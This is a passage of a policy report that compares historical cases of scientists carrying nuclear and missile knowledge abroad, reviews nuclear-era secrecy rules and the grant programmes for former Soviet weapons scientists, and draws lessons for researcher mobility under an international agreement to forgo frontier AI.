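Britain is the best test of what scientists could do without industrial capacity to spare. It had Frisch, Peierls and a favourable official report before the United States had a serious bomb project, but it couldn't spare the factories and electricity while German aircraft were bombing it. In 1943 it sent many of its scientists, including Frisch and Peierls, to work on the bomb in the United States, which had the industrial capacity to build it.

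### How far the case fits a promise on AI

The refugees' move is closest to route B, because they trained in one country and joined a project in another. Route A does not fit because they did not take what they learned back to Germany or Italy. The physicists who stayed in Germany only slightly resemble the team at home on route C, since they had never learned to build a bomb and had nothing to resume.

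Also, no country had promised to forgo nuclear weapons, and most of the refugees had not left simply for a better job. An exit ban on nuclear physicists in 1933 would have trapped people whom the German government was about to persecute and later murder. A treaty that asks a forgoing state to keep its researchers at home would have to allow for the possibility that the state will persecute them.

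A few émigré experts redirected a state that already had the industrial means. So on route B, the receiving state's chips and power supply matter at least as much as the number of researchers who arrive. A small group might persuade a government with large data centres to start a frontier project, but could do much less in a country without them.

The case may also overstate what such a group could add today. In 1940, officials didn't know whether a bomb was possible, and a few pages from two physicists could change their minds. Companies have already shown that frontier AI is possible, so hearing it from a researcher who moves now would matter less. But she can still bring the skill to build it sooner and with fewer failures.

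## Scientists who carried weapons knowledge to other states

Historians have used the cases of scientists whose knowledge reached another state during and after the Second World War to try to estimate how much sooner such help produces a weapon. The cases can be compared by what the scientist knew, whether documents went too, what the receiving state already had, and how much time it saved. Estimating the time saved means guessing what would have happened without the scientist's knowledge, and many of the people who made these guesses had a reputation to defend.

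### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the theorists at Los Alamos in August 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum, he calculated the energy of the explosion, specialised in implosion and watched the first test. Through a courier, he passed the Soviet Union what he knew, including early work on the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs never worked in the Soviet Union, so his case is mainly evidence about what a state can gain from written information.

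Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Later estimates are similar. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. According to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, told an interviewer that spies like Fuchs had saved one or two years at most. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies together, which would make Fuchs's share smaller.

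The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the later ones may simply repeat Dean's. Flerov also had a motive to keep the number low. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed in the 1990s that the bomb was based on their information, the scientists were so angry that they published the secret record of their own work. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid approaches that would fail, but said it had left them many questions to solve. (The nearest equivalent in AI is knowing which experiments have already failed.) A better check is the CIA's 1946 estimate, also in History Today, that the Soviet Union might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. The Soviet test came in August 1949, only months before the start of that range.

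Frank Close, a biographer of Fuchs, takes the stronger view that the stolen information formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*. Both views could be right, because a stolen design can be the basis of a bomb and still save only a year or two if producing the plutonium takes longer than working out the design. Flerov stressed that Soviet workers had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves.

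About two dozen scientists from the British mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, but the United States stopped sharing atomic secrets in 1946. The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, nearly six years later. The Soviet Union had papers from the American project but nobody on its staff who had worked at Los Alamos, and it tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Both states drew on the American plutonium design, and both took longer than the roughly three years the Manhattan Project had needed.

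That fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that even copying a weapon requires repeating much of the original work. It also fits a simpler explanation, that neither state had as much industrial capacity to spare as America. Either way, experienced staff did not make Britain faster than a state that had none but was willing to spend far more.

### German specialists after 1945

Between 1944 and 1947, Allied intelligence units wrote more than 3,000 reports on German research and identified the most important researchers, according to Physics Today. The United States began recruiting some of them in July 1945, at first in secret. Its best-known recruits had built the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp.

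In 1945 the Soviet Union used staff and machinery at two institutes in Germany to assemble V-2 rockets, and in May 1946 it decided to move the facilities and their experts to the Soviet Union, as War on the Rocks describes. That October, soldiers put more than 2,000 specialists from many fields on trains, giving most of them no choice.

The Soviet Union also sent engineers who could judge which German technology was worth taking. Boris Chertok, a 33-year-old aerospace engineer, went to Germany with orders to find and evaluate Nazi technology, especially the V-2, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. So did Sergei Korolev and Valentin Glushko, two rocket engineers whom the Soviet government had kept in the Gulag until the summer of 1944. By June 1946, Soviet researchers were already looking into a rocket that could carry a pilot.

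The two states then used their German rocket specialists differently. Soviet managers kept most of them apart from their own design teams and sent them home in the 1950s, after Korolev's engineers had learned to build a copy of the V-2. The United States gave Wernher von Braun's group more and more responsibility, eventually including the rocket that took astronauts to the moon. But the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, so keeping the experts can't have been decisive by itself. No estimate of the time saved is as widely accepted as the one for Fuchs. People, papers and finished rockets all arrived together, so it is almost impossible to say how much the people alone contributed.

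### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Soviet engineers developed the V-2 into a longer-range missile, the R-2, and in 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to pass it on to China. Qian Xuesen (formerly spelled Tsien Hsue-shen), who had trained in California, led the Chinese delegation at the technical talks.

Qian came to the United States as a student in 1935. He earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US Army Air Forces. He was preparing to apply for American citizenship when the government began to suspect him of being a communist. Officials stopped him from leaving and confined him to Los Angeles for five years, then sent him to China in September 1955. Day notes in *A dragon in winter* that the government never proved he was a communist or a spy.

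Dan Kimball, who had been undersecretary of the Navy, called Qian's expulsion the stupidest thing the United States ever did. In the popular account, China got its missiles because the United States expelled Qian. A 1998 briefing by the US Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that he had worked on the Titan missile and taken its technology to China, but Aftergood (2008) points out in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* that the first Titan development contract dates from October 1955, the month after Qian left.

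*Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations*, the Soviet minutes of a meeting on 11 September 1957, records Qian's description of a missile institute of only 541 people, about 400 of whom had left university that year or the year before. He told his hosts that China lagged significantly behind international levels and asked for help. According to The Independent, he had already decided that the pressing problem was "to teach, not immediately to do independent research".

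The Soviet Union gave China substantial help. *Report on Meetings Between Chinese and Soviet Representatives on Rocket Production* (1957) covers the transfer of the R-2 and of the S-75, an anti-aircraft missile, with models and technical documentation. Soviet officials also advised on how to organise and equip a research institute. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, conclude from Chinese and Russian archives that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was rewarding Mao Zedong for supporting him in a power struggle in June 1957. The help had little to do with Qian. Relations soon worsened, and the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home by August 1960. In Shen and Xia's view, their withdrawal slowed China's weapons work considerably but came too late to stop it.

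Wang Xiji, who had studied at Virginia Tech, offers a rough comparison with Qian. In November 1958 he took charge of a new civilian institute in Shanghai that was to build sounding rockets, small rockets that carry instruments into the upper atmosphere. According to *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), he had none of the foreign experts, instructors and equipment that Qian's academy had started with. His first design never left the test stand. His second, which the team fuelled with a bicycle pump, rose eight kilometres in February 1960. That November, Qian's academy launched a Chinese copy of the R-2, which could fly several hundred kilometres. The military programme also had more money and staff, so Soviet aid doesn't explain the whole difference, but an American education clearly wasn't enough by itself.

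Lewis (2009) says in *Qian Xuesen (1911-2009)* that Qian was not the principal designer of any Chinese rocket or satellite, and that dozens of other scientists, many of them also trained in the United States, made invaluable contributions. Qian's contribution was largely political. A report he gave to military leaders in March 1956 led to the creation of the committee that ran the missile programme, and in 1965 he helped persuade it to back a satellite. His enthusiasm sometimes did harm. At a meeting in June 1958 he set such an optimistic tone that the Academy of Sciences soon promised a satellite within fifteen months, but it took almost twelve years.

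These details come from Chinese histories vetted by political authorities. *The Celebrification of Qian Xuesen* (Geppert 2025) examines how the state has spent decades building up Qian as a national hero. The evidence in those histories that others designed the rockets is fairly believable because it runs against that effort. Qian himself objected to being called the father of Chinese missiles.

The expulsion probably helped China start earlier and train engineers faster. There is much less reason to think that China would otherwise have had no missiles, because the Soviet aid would very likely have come anyway and China had other engineers to receive it. Nobody seems to have a defensible estimate of how many years the expulsion saved.

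### Gernot Zippe's centrifuge

A gas centrifuge can enrich uranium in uranium-235 for use in a bomb. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Jesse Beams ran the Manhattan Project's centrifuge programme at the University of Virginia. In 1941 the programme received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, the method later used in the giant plants. But Beams never got his machines to run reliably, and the project dropped them in 1944.

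Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, solved the problem with Max Steenbeck in the early 1950s, while both were prisoners in the Soviet Union. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises research by R. Scott Kemp that identifies three changes. The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, with almost no friction. Loose bearings let it settle around its own centre of mass, which stopped the vibration. Electromagnetic fields turned it, as in an electric motor. Engineers had known the underlying techniques since about 1900.

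Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956. Fandom's *Gernott Zippe*, an enthusiasts' wiki page and so not the best authority, says that Soviet officials confiscated his notes and that he rebuilt the machine from memory after learning at a 1957 conference how far behind everyone else was. Wellerstein confirms that Zippe spent part of 1958 and 1959 at Beams's university, showing the Americans how to build it. His progress reports from Virginia, which included drawings and photographs, appear to have been unclassified. So within three years, what Zippe had carried in his head was on paper, as also happened with the trick of hanging a sapphire from a short thread.

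The United States tried to make centrifuge research secret again in 1960. By then, foreigners outside the country had done the crucial work, so the rule mostly restricted Americans while Europeans continued their research. Kemp counts at least twenty countries that have since built or acquired centrifuges, and thinks nearly any state could.

Zippe probably saved the West less than the fourteen years between 1944 and 1958, because the United States had hardly looked at centrifuges in that time. If the changes were as ordinary as Kemp says, somebody else might have found them within a few years of serious work. Zippe is important more because the centrifuge made enrichment cheaper. A centrifuge plant can be small and uses far less electricity than a gaseous diffusion plant, so a state no longer needed anything like the plants at Oak Ridge.

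### A. Q. Khan's designs and address book

In the 1970s the Dutch, German and British governments were developing Zippe-type centrifuges through a joint company, Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and lists of the firms that supplied the parts.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Pakistan started its weapons programme in about 1972, before Khan was involved. Pakistan lacked both expertise and technology, so it set up a procurement network and sent agents to its embassies to buy what it needed. The buyers learned from Khan's lists which companies to approach. A physicist with only the drawings would probably have had to try several unsuitable suppliers before finding one that could make special steel and tiny bearings to the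 right standard.

Pakistan still needed years of work and did not produce weapons-grade uranium until the 1980s. Khan probably saved Pakistan more time than Fuchs saved the Soviet Union, because Pakistan started with much less. There is no settled estimate, however, and Khan later had strong reasons to exaggerate his role.

### Libya's boxes of parts

Libya tried to buy centrifuge technology twice. In the 1980s a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, began a centrifuge programme at the Tajoura research centre near Tripoli. When he finished in 1992, Libya could not produce a working centrifuge, though it had gained some useful skills, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. From 1997 a smuggling network run by Khan sold Libya complete centrifuges, components and documents on weapon design. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, blames the poor results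 on the limited capacity of Libyan science and industry to absorb what the country had bought.

The cost of Libya's nuclear weapons programme is uncertain. The ruler's son, Saif Qadhafi, put the total at about $40 million, while Western officials said Libya had paid Pakistani scientists as much as $100 million for their help, according to an NTI fact sheet. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003 without having come close to building a bomb.

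Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials, describes Libya's nuclear programme in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another. She attributes this to how Muammar Gaddafi ruled. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she explains that a dictator who weakens ministries so that they can't threaten him also loses the means to plan a complicated project and check its progress. He may believe that everything is going well when nothing works. Her *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* reports that scientists in Iraq kept to the technologies they preferred even after these had failed.

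Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, argues more generally in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that weapons programmes do well when leaders let scientists work as professionals, and stall when leaders interfere or use the programme to reward loyalty. A hired expert may know exactly how to balance a rotor, but he can't do much about bad management, such as a workshop that delivers the wrong part or a minister who won't read an honest report.

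Stalin and Mao were dictators who terrorised scientists, yet both got the bomb, and Iraq, under a ruler similar to Libya's, came much closer than Libya did. This is partly because a dictator can protect one programme from his own methods. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against intellectuals and officials, senior leaders managed to shield China's nuclear and missile work. According to Kulacki and Lewis, they failed to protect the satellite programme at the Academy of Sciences. Its leading advocate, Zhao Jiuzhang, a first-rate scientist who had returned to China after earning his doctorate in Germany, lost his posts in the campaign and killed himself in October 1968.

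### The cases side by side

| Case | What the person knew | What else went | What the receiving state had | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs, Soviet Union | Implosion, bomb yield, early hydrogen bomb work | Documents only; he stayed in the West | Strong physicists and a large state project | 6 months to 2 years |
| German rocket engineers, United States | V-2 design and production | Reports, papers and rockets | Large industry, some rocket research | No settled estimate |
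| German rocket engineers, Soviet Union | V-2 design and production | Machinery and rockets | Its own experienced rocket engineers | No settled estimate |
| Zippe, United States and Western Europe | How to make a centrifuge run reliably | Reportedly no notes | Good laboratories and industry | Unknown; revived a method the US had dropped |
| Qian, China | Rocket science and American research methods | No proven secrets; Soviet missiles came separately | Very few specialists | No settled estimate |
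| Khan, Pakistan | Urenco's centrifuges | Designs and supplier lists | A funded programme with little expertise | No settled estimate, probably years |
| Foreign expert and Khan's network, Libya | Centrifuge design | Centrifuges, parts and weapon documents | Money and weak institutions | No bomb |

Only Fuchs's row has a number, so any pattern is a matter of judgement. The outcomes follow the fourth column more closely than the second. States that could already run a large technical project used imported knowledge to go faster, while Libya, which couldn't, gained almost nothing from the large amount it received. In most of the successful cases, the state also received documents or hardware along with the person's help.

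Pakistan is a partial exception. It succeeded despite a weak industrial base, but it had a determined organisation and bought abroad what it couldn't make. Zippe is a more difficult exception for anyone designing an agreement. He had no missile or reactor to deliver, and his knowledge mattered because it reduced the industrial work needed.

A state that agreed to forgo frontier AI but had a strong AI industry would resemble the Soviet Union more than Libya, so a returning researcher could plausibly save it a year or two if it broke its promise and had the chips. A researcher who brought home a method that needed a tenth of the compute would be more like Zippe, and one who knew which companies rent out chips with few checks on customers would have something like Khan's supplier lists.

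### The moves that nobody wrote up

All but one of these cases became famous because a weapon followed. The exception is Libya's foreign expert, a centrifuge specialist who spent years at Tajoura and left without producing a working machine. His time there is on record largely because Libya opened its programme to international inspectors after giving it up. If Gaddafi had let the work lapse instead, hardly anyone would know about it.

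Many scientists probably moved to another state without helping a weapons programme, and left no trace in the histories. More than 2,000 specialists went to the Soviet Union in 1946, but histories of the bomb and the rocket mention only a few dozen. If historians knew of six moves and five had helped a weapons programme, the share that helped would appear to be 83%. If another 50 unrecorded moves had come to nothing, the actual share would be 5 in 56, or 9%. The famous cases probably contributed a good deal to the fear behind the redirection programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists.

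The record may also be missing successes. A state that got useful help from a foreign scientist and was never caught has little reason to disclose it, and the scientist has even less. Fuchs escaped detection for years, and if he had never confessed, historians might have credited the 1949 test entirely to Soviet physicists.

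## How nuclear-era controls on scientists performed

American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs from old Soviet telegrams in 1949, about four years after he handed over the design of the plutonium bomb. Governments have since tried to stop nuclear knowledge from spreading by making it illegal to share and, after the Soviet Union collapsed, by paying the people who had it to do other work. Both methods depend on identifying who has the knowledge, which governments have often done badly.

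### Five rules on sharing nuclear knowledge

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data, in the US Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 | Anyone who has the data | Disclosing secret nuclear data | Security checks, counter-intelligence, confessions |
| 10 CFR Part 810, a US regulation | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Helping foreign nuclear programmes without permission | Company reports, admissions, tip-offs |
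| Nonproliferation Treaty (1968) | Member states | Helping others to get nuclear weapons, or accepting such help | Intelligence, inspections of nuclear material |
| Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) | All states | Letting private groups or individuals get or pass on weapons | States' reports about themselves |
| Security Council resolution 1737 (2006), paragraph 17 | All states, as a request | Specialised teaching of Iranian nationals | States' reports about themselves |

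The strictest of these rules covers Restricted Data. Under the 1954 Act, this category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using them to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. An idea in these fields is therefore secret as soon as someone has it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment used only unclassified sources, yet censors removed much of the report on their work.

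In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court has settled whether the government can keep a private citizen's own ideas secret. The rule is easier to enforce on people with security clearances, who accept background checks and let officials review what they publish. However, Klaus Fuchs had a clearance and still passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

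Part 810 covers unclassified, nonpublic technology that reaches foreign persons inside or outside the United States, according to National Law Review. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page lists "knowledge and expertise" among the things a person can transfer, so a conversation can break the rule. Companies may help civilian nuclear programmes in approved destinations if they report it afterwards. There were 51 such destinations by June 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Companies need the Energy Secretary's permission, case by case, to help programmes anywhere else or to help any destination with enrichment or other sensitive technologies.

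The rule suits a small industry whose members the regulator already knows. When the Department of Energy (2015) revised the rule, it expected about 145 organisations to file reports or applications, about three each per year on average. The department also noted that many permissions under the old version had allowed foreign employees to work in American jobs. An industry group wanted a tighter definition of "assistance", but the department kept it open-ended so that nobody could escape the rule by renaming an activity.

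Even so, a breach can go on for years. Allen Ho, an American engineer, recruited other US-based engineers to help China's largest nuclear power company with reactor components. Prosecutors said this lasted from 1997 to 2016, the Times Free Press reported. According to King's College London, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, admitted his part to his employer's inspector general, who brought in the FBI. Ho pleaded guilty and received 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. Because his client built civilian power stations, the case shows more about how slowly such help comes to light than about how dangerous it is.

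The international rules bind governments. The Nonproliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to help any other state make nuclear weapons. The other members promise not to make them or accept help with making them, but no equivalent clause forbids them to help one another. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count nuclear material, and their counts do not change when a scientist emigrates. The treaty also encourages members to exchange scientific information for peaceful uses, so most nuclear teaching is legal.

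The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 soon after A. Q. Khan's smuggling network came to light. It requires every state to prohibit non-state actors, meaning people who act without a state's lawful authority, from making or transferring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A physicist who takes a salaried post in another government's weapons programme has that authority, so the resolution fits that case poorly.

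Paragraph 17 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)*, on teaching, comes closest to a rule about knowledge itself. It "calls upon" states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missiles. The trade bans begin with "decides", the word the Council uses for binding measures. States had 60 days to report what they had done about paragraph 17. But the mandate of the committee that examines alleged violations lists eight other paragraphs and not this one. Instead, the committee was told to ask the IAEA what the agency had done about paragraph 17. This looks like a numbering mistake, since paragraph 16 covers the IAEA's own assistance to Iran.

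The resolution's other controls on people were also mild. World Nuclear News' *Iran rebuked by sanctions* reports that negotiators dropped a mandatory travel ban at Russia's insistence. The resolution lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran. European governments had it restored in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute the validity of the restoration.

In 2008 the Netherlands went further than the Council had required and barred Iranian nationals from certain courses and nuclear sites. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful discrimination. Almost all the students affected by such a ban have nothing to do with weapons. A ban on teaching AI to citizens of a state that has agreed to forgo frontier AI would have the same fault on a larger scale.

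### How the grants worked

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and many Soviet weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay. In 1991, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 60,000 weapons experts were at risk of selling their skills.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by founding the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began work in 1994. A smaller counterpart, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, started work in Kyiv the next year. Both paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. By its own count, the Moscow centre had supported roughly 70,000 people and committed more than $800 million by about 2010, when Russia announced that it would leave.

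The US Department of Energy started its own programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), in 1994. IPP had spent about $309 million by 2007, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department reported that the programme had supplemented the salaries of more than 16,770 people and helped create 2,790 lasting jobs in private companies.

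For a typical IPP grant, an American national laboratory drafted a proposal and listed the foreign participants as having direct, indirect or no weapons experience. An American company had to match the government's contribution in money, staff time or equipment, because the programme aimed to produce something the company could sell. After officials approved the project, participants declared their weapons experience on a form, which the director of their institute and then the ministry above it certified. The scientists sent their results to the American laboratory, and an intermediary, often one of the two centres, paid the money into their personal bank accounts. Scientists at nine of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said their payments had arrived three months to a year late.

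In the 97 projects for which GAO had complete payment records, 6,453 people received $25.1 million, or about $3,900 each over the life of a project. That modest sum made a real difference to a Russian physicist in the late 1990s, when many institutes couldn't pay salaries regularly.

From 2004, the programme also worked in Iraq and Libya. In Iraq it had spent about $2.7 million by May 2007 and approved 29 short projects, including studies of radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. Officials at the laboratory running most of them said that few had any commercial potential. The Libyan work had cost $934,000, of which $910,000 went to the American national laboratories for managing it and only $24,000 was spent in Libya. The Libyan government had said it would keep paying its roughly 200 former weapons scientists, so the programme focused on helping the Tajoura centre, where the foreign centrifuge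 expert had once worked, move into desalination. It is hard to see how the grants could have made the scientists more willing to stay, since their own government was already paying them.

### Who received the money

GAO found that 3,472 of the 6,453 people, or 54%, had claimed no weapons experience. They received $10.1 million, about 40% of the total. The department's guidance required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant experience from Soviet times, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. In addition, 972 people were born in 1970 or later and so were probably too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, though some of them may be among the 3,472 who claimed no experience.

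Some individual cases were worse than the averages. The department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people for a project on straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, but the project eventually paid 24 people, only five of whom were on the original list. The department also supported a study of microorganisms at a Russian institute as a former biological weapons laboratory. It cancelled that project in the same month that the project leader told auditors that neither he nor the institute had ever worked on biological weapons.

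The 54% may not hold for the whole programme. GAO chose 207 of the 929 projects by judgement instead of at random, and fewer than half of those had complete payment records. The figure also depends on what scientists reported about themselves, and some may have hidden weapons work. Three officials at American laboratories said Russian law forbade asking participants about their backgrounds. When an earlier audit found that 90% of the people on one project lacked weapons experience, laboratory officials called the auditors "just plain wrong" and said the scientists had instructions not to discuss such experience. GAO replied that the project leader and others had been free to declare it on their payment forms. After up to ten stages of review, American officials still couldn't agree on which of the scientists had built weapons.

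The job figures were also unreliable. One Russian institute had reported 350 new jobs but could account for at most 160, mostly part-time. Another project supposedly created 510 jobs, but more than 400 of them depended on a separate Department of Energy contract, and by the time of the audit at most 12 people were still doing related work.

The department claimed 2,790 jobs in total, but 898 were part-time, so some of the scientists in those jobs may also have kept working at a weapons institute. Officials at ten of the 22 institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have moved to the United States or Western Europe. The grants were thus helping to keep the institutes open while preventing moves that were mostly harmless. Arnaudo adds in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some of the facilities the programme supported were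 supplying technology and expertise for Russia's construction of the Bushehr nuclear power plant in Iran.

These findings don't show whether the grants stopped anyone from selling weapons knowledge, because GAO measured who received the money. A programme that wastes half its budget can still succeed with the other half. Learning whether this one had worked required asking the scientists.

### What Russian scientists told a survey

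For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes while Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq. Half had received a Western grant, 12% had applied unsuccessfully, and 38% had never applied.

About a fifth said that they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Ball described the effect of grants in a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* Among scientists with a Western grant, 12% would consider such a move, compared with 25% of the others. If the groups were equal in size and each scientist's answer was independent, the 95% interval for this gap of 13 percentage points is about 7 to 19, so it is unlikely to be chance. (The two percentages average 18.5%,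 slightly below the 21% Ball gave for the whole sample. Missing answers or a statistical adjustment might explain the difference.)

The gap is real, but the grants may not have caused it. Western funders chose whom to support, and scientists with good publications and Western contacts were probably less interested in working in North Korea to begin with. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a conference paper by Ball and Gerber, offers a partial answer. It reports that Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. If grants merely marked out better scientists, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern. But Western grants may also have marked out scientists who already had contacts in the West. A cleaner test would compare applicants who barely qualified for a grant with those who just missed.

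The survey also missed the people who mattered most, because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons complex, refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The US State Department's grant programme paid for the study, and Ball's laboratory helped to run IPP projects, so neither was neutral. Saying that one would consider a job in Iran is also very different from taking one, although some who would have gone may not have admitted it to an interviewer.

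The survey complicates GAO's criticism of paying young scientists. Older scientists were less likely to consider moving, and past weapons work made no difference. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later study of the same 602 people, found that younger scientists more often put individual interests ahead of social responsibility. So the scientists most willing to leave may have been those with the least weapons knowledge to sell. Paying them would make sense only if they were likely to acquire that knowledge later, as officials at Livermore argued they might.

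### Why so few weapons scientists went

*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000. Tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for money as traders and handymen in Russian cities. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons scientists. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

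The grants can't explain why there was no exodus in the first years, because the main programmes began paying only after state funding had collapsed. If money alone had kept people from leaving, the exodus should have come before the grants did. Many of the institute officials GAO interviewed remembered the programme as particularly useful in the late 1990s, so the grants may have helped more then.

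Attachment to home probably mattered a good deal. Even among scientists without a Western grant, three-quarters told Ball and Gerber that they wouldn't consider working in the four countries. Respondents generally put Russia's interests above their own, and a majority favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. Yet thousands of Russian scientists emigrated, mostly to richer countries, so attachment may explain less than the fact that a job in California was more attractive than one in North Korea.

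State controls stopped some scientists who were willing to leave. In late 1992, Russian security officers turned back several dozen missile specialists and relatives at a Moscow airport as they were leaving for North Korea. In July 1998, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds, according to Parrish and Robinson (2000). They use the case to argue that the danger had shifted from emigration to "brain drain through training", in which students travel to learn from experts who stay at home, so a count of departing scientists would miss it.

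Demand was also weaker than Western governments had feared. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet biological weapons laboratory at Obolensk, was so short of work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In 1993 he tried the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, and reportedly got no response. Few governments wanted such scientists, and some that did, such as Libya's, couldn't have made much use of them. But a weapons programme may need only a dozen good specialists, so weak demand for thousands of scientists is only moderately reassuring.

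Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed, since they all operated at once in the same country. The timing makes it hard to attribute most of the effect to the grants, and the airport case shows that attachment and weak demand weren't always enough. It seems likely that most scientists had something better to do, either in the West or at home.

### What would differ for AI

The most important difference is demand. Only a few foreign governments might have hired a weapons scientist in 1992, and most of them were poor or isolated. AI researchers can choose among rich companies in many countries, and most researchers who took a job abroad would earn more and live in a pleasant city. The small exodus from Russia is therefore weak evidence that AI researchers would stay in a country that gave up frontier AI.

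Pay would also make grants far more expensive. In 2025, newspapers reported that Meta had offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each. One such offer would have paid everyone in GAO's 97 projects four times over. Most researchers earn much less than that, and a forgoing state would only have to make up the difference between permitted work and frontier work. But suppose the difference were $200,000 a year for 5,000 people. The cost would be $1 billion a year, about 36 times what Congress gave the IPP programme in 2007. (Some draft agreements propose paying or employing researchers in this way.)

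The number of people might be manageable. Carnegie's figures imply that about 10,500 people with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference worked in China, compared with the 60,000 Soviet experts in the 1991 estimate. Far fewer of them would have worked on a frontier training run. However, the Soviet group shrank to about 35,000 by 2006, after its programmes ended, while universities in a state that forgoes frontier AI would keep training new AI researchers every year.

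Finding the right AI researchers would be harder than finding Soviet weapons scientists was, because most AI researchers work for private companies. The Soviet scientists worked at state institutes, many in closed cities, and a ministry could certify who they were. An AI company knows which of its employees understand its training methods, but it has strong reasons not to share their names with rivals or governments. Staff also change employers often, so any list would soon be out of date.

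AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data either, and creating one now would mean imposing secrecy on a field whose researchers have published openly for decades. A rule like Part 810, which requires permission for some kinds of unclassified help, would be less drastic, and the United States already has similar rules for some non-nuclear technology. But officials would have to keep deciding which know-how was still nonpublic, and training settings might be obsolete before officials had processed an application to share them.

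Redirection would also work differently for AI researchers. A bomb designer who spends ten years on desalination gets out of practice, but an engineer who trains permitted AI models keeps using many of the same skills. A grant that keeps a team of such engineers content and together also keeps it ready to restart forbidden work, which is the danger on route C. The agreement's drafters would have to choose between leaving the team in one place, where inspectors could watch it, and spreading its members among other employers, where they would lose the habit of working together but be harder to track.

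## Killing and coercion of nuclear scientists

Some governments have tried to stop weapons knowledge from spreading by threatening or killing scientists, rather than through grants and secrecy rules. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to stop an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries did this, to scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Whitlark had earlier counted 48 killings, according to the Notre Dame International Security Center. The larger figure includes people who survived.

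Israel is the admitted or suspected attacker in most of the best-known cases.

| Who | When | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| German rocket engineers in Egypt | 1962–63 | Israel, as its former officials have described |
| Yahya el-Mashad, working for Iraq | June 1980 | Attributed to Israel, never admitted |
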